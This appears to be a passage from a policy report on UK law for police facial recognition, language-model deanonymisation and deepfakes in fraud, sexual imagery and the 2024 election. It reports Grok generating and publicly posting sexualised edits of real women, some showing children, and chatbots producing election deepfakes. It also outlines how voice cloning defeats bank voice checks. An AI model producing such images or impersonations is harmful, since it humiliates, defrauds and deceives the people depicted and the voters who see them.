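Carlo was also taking the Met to court, together with Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom officers had stopped near London Bridge in February 2024. The software had matched Thompson to his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), officers asked Thompson to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Chiswick had presented the officer's judgement as a safeguard against false alerts, but it did not prevent the identity check or the threat of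 arrest.

Carlo and Thompson argued that the Met's policy of September 2024 left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras and against whom. In April 2026 the court unanimously rejected their claim. It found that the policy had fixed the faults identified in the Bridges case, since it allowed the cameras only in three situations:

- at hotspots for crime or missing persons
- to protect major events and important sites
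- where intelligence suggests that a particular person on the list will be present

The policy also sets rules for watchlists and requires officers to assess whether each deployment is proportionate. The claimants said that the Met could call almost any busy place a hotspot, partly because the policy lets it draw on "operational experience". The judges replied that this phrase meant the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, and that many busy places would not qualify as hotspots.

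The ruling settles less than the result suggests. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the public sector equality duty, so the court did not decide either point. It also did not rule on the policy in force when officers stopped Thompson, which the Met had since replaced. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) highlights how much this narrow challenge left unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reports the claimants' defeat and a planned appeal.

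Police won on proportionality in the Bridges case and did not have to argue it in Thompson's. In both cases, the judges concentrated on whether officers were following clear enough rules. The committee's "balance" has therefore restrained police less in court than the requirement to write down whom they are looking for and where.

### A new law, promised but not yet introduced

On 4 December 2025, the government opened a consultation on a law for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. In a statement that day, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), ministers said the questions they still had to answer included how to balance people's rights against the needs of the police. Big Brother Watch complained in its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition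 had spread through police forces and private companies without any specific legislation.

The government replied on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). It promised a statute with specific powers and duties, and a new independent body to take over and extend the work of the existing watchdogs. If a police force broke the rules, the body could ask a court for an injunction to stop the force from using the technology. Police would also have to follow a statutory code and have their systems independently tested for bias. The plan is close to what Birtwistle and Oswald asked for in 2023, and it would give policing the single overseer that the committee's recommendation lacked.

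The limit on when police may use the cameras looks weaker. The Home Office said the law would allow them only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", which is probably true of Oxford Street on most days. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover everything that police already do. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders. They arrested seven for breaching orders or registration rules and checked the other 79 without arresting them.

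William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked which safeguards would go into the Act and which into the code. Ministers could probably change the code more easily. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

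Police are already expanding their use of facial recognition. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans. The Met planned to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). Privacy International (2026) noted that in November the Met began a six-month trial that lets 100 officers identify people on the spot with their phones. Webster expects forces to build facial recognition into existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones. That would bring police much closer to the linked system that Clark asked about, and Parliament has yet to decide whether they should have it.

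### Identifying people from their words and photographs

The committee's privacy challenge covered any use of AI to identify people, but the committee took little evidence on this outside policing. Language models can identify people without a watchlist or a street camera. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2025 that a model can sometimes tell where a photograph was taken. He said this could expose someone who had reported human rights abuses anonymously, but could also help investigators find where the abuses happened.

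Models can also infer personal details from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), published during Clark's inquiry, Staab and colleagues tested whether models could guess attributes such as location, income and sex from people's posts on Reddit, a discussion site. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues used models to match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. In their most successful test, the models found 68% of the matches, with nine in ten of their answers correct, while the best older method found almost none.

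The law offers less protection here than against police cameras. Data protection law covers companies and public bodies that identify people in this way, but exempts individuals acting for purely personal reasons. The Information Commissioner may therefore be unable to act against someone who uses a chatbot to unmask an anonymous critic or find a former partner, although stalking and harassment are crimes however the offender found the victim.

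## How AI misrepresents people, and the 2024 general election

The photographs and recordings that help AI identify people also let it imitate them. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee treated this as a single challenge, but its evidence covered three problems: fraud, sexual images and political deception. The committee worried most about political deception because an election was due, but it was the least visible of the three in 2024.

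### How people make and spread deepfakes

AI can easily fake a person's voice. Developers train a voice-cloning program on speech from thousands of people, so that it learns how to turn text into speech and how voices differ. The user then gives it a recording of the target, sometimes less than a minute long. The program converts the recording into numbers that describe the voice, and uses them to speak whatever the user types in that voice.

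One kind of video program redraws the mouth in real footage to match new audio. Another puts one person's face on someone else's body. Newer generators can produce a whole scene from a photograph and a written instruction.

The maker then posts the fake, often from an anonymous account. If early viewers react to it, the platform's recommendation software tends to show it to more people. Replies count as reactions, including those from people asking whether the clip is real. Fraudsters can buy adverts instead of relying on reactions to spread the fake.

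There are four main ways to stop a fake, each with a weakness. The company that makes the tool can refuse certain requests or hide a watermark in the output, but people can run some programs on their own computers without these safeguards. A platform can label a fake, show it to fewer people or remove it, but has to find it first. Fact-checkers can trace the original footage, but this takes time. Courts can punish the person who made the fake, but only if police can identify them and they live where the courts can enforce the law.

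Detecting fakes automatically is still difficult. The Brennan Center, an American research institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently challenged election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made.

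### Three harms under one heading

Paul Fleming, the general secretary of the actors' union Equity, told the committee that AI could create "something completely new that never happened". He gave the example of turning a series of still images into a video of a politician saying something they did not want to say, "or perhaps something that they do want to say".

The interim report also cited a July 2023 video in which a fake Martin Lewis, Britain's best-known consumer finance journalist, exploited people's trust in him to promote an investment supposedly backed by Elon Musk. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that fraudsters could also use cloned voices to get past the checks that many banks run on telephone customers. These systems store measurements of a customer's voice, which fraudsters try to reproduce with a clone, and accept callers whose voices are similar enough.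 Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, whose work the committee cited through a news report, beat the weaker systems they tested up to 99% of the time within six attempts. Against a stronger system, made by Amazon, they succeeded in about 10% of four-second attacks. These results show a serious weakness in voice checks, though a bank that also asks for a password or a code has another defence.

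The committee quoted Steve Rolf, a researcher at the University of Sussex, who feared that social media could tip a close election by discouraging wavering voters from turning out. His concern was about what platforms' algorithms recommend, which can affect turnout without any faked content, so a rule against deepfakes would not address it.

These harms need different remedies. A fraudulent video works only if people believe it, so a warning label or a second check at the bank can stop the fraud. A sexual deepfake humiliates the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a label doesn't help them. Political fakes are harder to regulate because many are jokes, and a law against lies about candidates may also stop satire. The committee's final heading, that people who misrepresent others "must be held accountable", suits fraud and sexual deepfakes much better than political fakes.

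Fraud and sexual images also make up a large part of the deepfakes people encounter. In *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. On average, 15% reported exposure to harmful deepfakes, including pornography and scams.

### The law on sexual deepfakes

Since January 2024 it had been a crime in England and Wales to share a sexual deepfake without consent, but making one was still legal. The Conservative government proposed an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill to change this, and MPs added the new offence on 15 May 2024. Some of the committee's members had attended an event in Parliament on the problem, organised around a *Glamour* magazine survey. The committee called the amendment "a necessary step".

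The bill fell nine days later, when Parliament closed for the election. The committee had asked the next government to bring in a similar offence "as soon as is practicable", and Labour did so through the Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025. The Act makes it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. The offence the committee had welcomed applied only if the maker wanted to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification, so prosecutors now have to prove much less about why someone made the image.

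However, ministers did not bring the offence into force straight away. Around the new year of 2026, users of X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some pictures showed children. X first restricted the image tool to paying users, which Downing Street condemned as turning unlawful images into a premium service. X later said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Musk, who owns X, accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor it.

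On 12 January Ofcom, the regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation into X. Ministers promised to bring the new offence into force and to ban tools designed to produce fake nudes. The offence took effect in February 2026, nineteen months after the election. Even if it had started earlier, it would have been of limited use against Grok, because it targets the person who asks for an image, and here one company was supplying the tool, generating the pictures and publishing them. The committee had thought of platforms as distributing fakes that other people made.

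### What the committee asked for before the election

In its final report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said misrepresentation had become increasingly visible in politics. It gave two examples, both from November 2023. One was a fake audio clip of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, calling for Remembrance weekend to be postponed. Margetts recalls in *The AI election that wasn't* that Khan thought the clip had almost caused "serious disorder". The other was a fake video of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, promoting an investment scheme. Like the Martin Lewis video, it was a fraud, though it used a politician's face.

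Other evidence from the time has the same problem. Mishcon de Reya's *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024) describes more than 100 Facebook video adverts that impersonated Rishi Sunak and may have reached 400,000 people, but these too promoted a bogus investment. A better example of political deception is an audio clip from October 2023 in which Starmer seemed to swear at an aide over a forgotten iPad. Southern's *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and 'deep fakes'* reports that it received well over a million views.

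The committee also quoted the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which thought the biggest threat was AI's ability "to enable existing techniques". The centre rightly expected AI to help people write false stories, run more convincing bots and edit media, all of which they were already doing.

The committee made three requests:

- Government and regulators should protect the coming campaign, drawing on the Defending Democracy Taskforce, which brings together ministers, intelligence agencies and industry to counter foreign interference.
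- If platforms were slow to remove malign election deepfakes or helped to spread them, regulators should fine them and hold their senior leaders personally liable.
- The government should run a public awareness campaign about AI-assisted misrepresentation.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X promised to use technology against AI content meant to deceive voters. The commitments were voluntary, so a regulator could not punish a company for breaking them.

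Ministers had answered most of this before the report came out, saying three recent laws could help. The Elections Act 2022 requires online campaign material to show who is behind it. The National Security Act 2023 criminalises interference on behalf of a foreign power. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false and intends to cause "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm. It also requires platforms to tackle illegal content.

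Each law has significant gaps. A fake can carry its promoter's name and still deceive people. Most people who made viral fakes in 2024 had no known link to a foreign state, and someone who lies about a politician usually wants to change votes, not to injure the audience. More importantly, the platform duties were not yet in force. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to March 2025, eight months after the election, so Ofcom could not have used them to punish a slow platform during the campaign. Even now, the Act exposes senior managers to prosecution only in limited cases, such as withholding information from Ofcom. It does not make them liable for leaving up a political deepfake.

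### Sixteen viral cases

The Alan Turing Institute's security centre watched for AI-generated disinformation throughout June and July 2024. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* reports that the centre confirmed 16 viral cases in the UK campaign and 11 in the French and European elections combined. The centre found no conclusive evidence that any of this content meaningfully affected a result. Stockwell gave MPs two reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*: there was little AI-generated disinformation compared with ordinary false claims, and the people who consumed it often already agreed with its message.

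The makers were mostly members of the public. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), an article by the same centre, says many of them claimed to be joking or trolling. A Russian-linked operation did use chatbots to rewrite news stories about Ukraine, but it left its prompts in many of the articles, and few people engaged with the articles.

For *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns*, Anstead and Cammaerts (2025) of the London School of Economics set up dummy accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. On each platform, one account followed prominent people on the left and another followed those on the right. Their assistants checked the feeds every day from 1 June to 12 July and saved any misleading image or video.

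The researchers collected 161 items in the UK, of which 41% were AI-generated and 49% were images or videos doctored by simpler means. They judged only 14% of the collection credible, and the AI content was less credible than the rest. Just over half was satire or humour, such as a video of Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, playing the computer game Minecraft.

The two counts are compatible because the Turing centre looked for confirmed cases that had gone viral, whereas the LSE team saved anything misleading that reached its eight dummy accounts, however few people saw it. Both counts are incomplete because neither team could see inside private groups, and the dummy accounts never liked or shared posts, so the platforms had little information for choosing what to show them.

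Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, reached a similar conclusion after spending more than 450 hours monitoring the campaign. It found that traditional spin and false stories on social media mattered more than sophisticated deepfakes. Its software searched 136 million words of articles, transcripts and posts, a method better suited to finding false statements than false pictures.

Surveys give a more alarming impression, mainly because they define deepfakes broadly. Ofcom questioned 2,000 adults in each of four weeks for its *UK General Election news and opinion-formation survey 2024* (2024). Overall, 27% thought they had seen a deepfake in the previous week, and 46% did not know. Ofcom had defined a deepfake for them as any audio, image, video or text created with AI, which would include a harmless leaflet written by ChatGPT. Only 21% were confident they could spot one. Margetts cites a Turing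 survey in which about 6% recalled seeing a political deepfake, while over 90% worried that deepfakes could increase distrust or manipulate opinion.

### Votes, trust and harassment

With a count of 16 and a Labour majority of 174 seats, deepfakes are very unlikely to have changed the national result. The count is much weaker evidence about any one constituency. Hours before polls opened, an audio clip went viral on X in which Wes Streeting, a senior Labour politician, seemed to abuse a member of the public over the war in Gaza. The BBC's *This wasn't the social media election everyone expected* confirmed that the incident never happened. Streeting held Ilford North by only 528 votes, so he would have lost his seat if 265 of his voters had switched to the runner-up.

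McLoughlin, in *The threat to democracy that wasn't*, thinks this case deserves more study. He found the fake audio in the campaign more convincing than the fake video, which was mostly poorly made financial scams. But Labour had already lost support in Ilford over Gaza, and nobody has measured how many local voters heard the clip or believed it, so Streeting may have lost hundreds of votes because of it, or none.

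The effect on trust is even harder to measure, because people can start doubting genuine material without seeing a fake. Stockwell describes a candidate whose profile picture looked as if AI had edited it. A rumour spread that he did not exist, and he received online abuse. He was real, so a count of deepfakes would miss the harm done to him. Public awareness campaigns therefore have good reason to be careful, because teaching people that anything might be fake may make the problem worse.

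A fake can hurt its target without going viral. The Turing centre saw harassment rise against people depicted in the fakes. Some women politicians also discovered sexual deepfakes of themselves, and Stockwell warns that this could discourage women from standing. The BBC's *Over half of general election candidates faced abuse* reports the Electoral Commission's finding that 13% of candidates suffered serious threats, abuse or intimidation. The published figure does not separate AI-generated abuse from the rest, so we cannot tell from it how much deepfakes contributed.

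Three weeks after the election, false claims spread about the identity of the man who had murdered three girls in Southport, and riots followed in several towns. The most damaging claim was an invented name for the killer, which took only a few words to type. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Impact of Disinformation* contrasts this episode with the quiet election campaign.

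### From the riots to a new elections bill

The riots prompted the committee's new members, under the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, to investigate social media. In July 2025 they reported that the online safety regime had "major holes". They called for legislation on generative AI and a new body to regulate digital advertising, according to Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*. The government rejected both in its reply, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 17 October 2025. It pointed to Ofcom and the AI Security Institute, much as it had pointed to Ofcom in its January 2025 reply to Clark's committee.

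Refusing to act on advertising was the weaker of these decisions. Scammers bought adverts to distribute many of the fakes of Sunak and Starmer, so checking who pays for an advert would hinder them without anyone having to judge whether a video is real. The Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to keep out fraudulent adverts, but this duty was not yet in force when ministers replied.

The government has partly answered the committee on public awareness. *Beyond the Vote* reports that by January 2026 the government was funding local media literacy projects and launching a pilot campaign on digital resilience. But in an Electoral Commission survey cited in Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill*, 76% said that too little was being done about misinformation in elections.

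The Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age to 16, gave Parliament a chance to write specific rules. At the end of November 2026, peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reports that the government refused, arguing there was no "reliable" way to tell what AI had made.

The lack of a reliable detector is a strong argument against making platforms automatically remove every political deepfake, but a poor one against a narrow criminal offence, because a court can hear evidence about a particular video. Parliament banned sexual deepfakes without waiting for a reliable detector. Satire is a better reason for caution, since a simple ban would cover Farage's Minecraft video.

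Existing election law also covers more than the debate suggested. The Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct that are meant to affect the result. It also prohibits knowingly publishing a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, if the aim is to help a rival. In Ireland in October 2025, a deepfake showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Publishing such a video in Britain could already be an offence, whether or not it was made with AI.

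The clearest gap is outside elections. The same month, a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime, the same conclusion they had reached about the Khan audio. Freeman could sue for defamation, but that is expensive, and difficult if the video's creator is anonymous. A law against realistic fakes made to deceive people about a politician's words or party would help him, and could exempt obvious parody.

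Fakes may have become more common since 2024, but the polling does not prove it. *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports that 30% of voters surveyed said they had seen AI-generated content about a candidate or politician before the May 2026 local elections. This is not directly comparable with Ofcom's 27% in 2024, because Ofcom asked about a single week and included text. Both surveys also relied on people recognising AI content, and only about a fifth of Ofcom's respondents were confident they could.

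The Electoral Commission is building a system to warn candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearing on social media. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, believes a fake like the one of Connolly would move "a significant amount of votes" in Britain. Connolly won despite the fake. Rangarajan also said the commission had seen signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one UK election. This is closer to what Rolf warned Clark's committee about, but the new system would not detect it. The system should let candidates deny a deepfake sooner, but platforms would still decide whether to take the video down.
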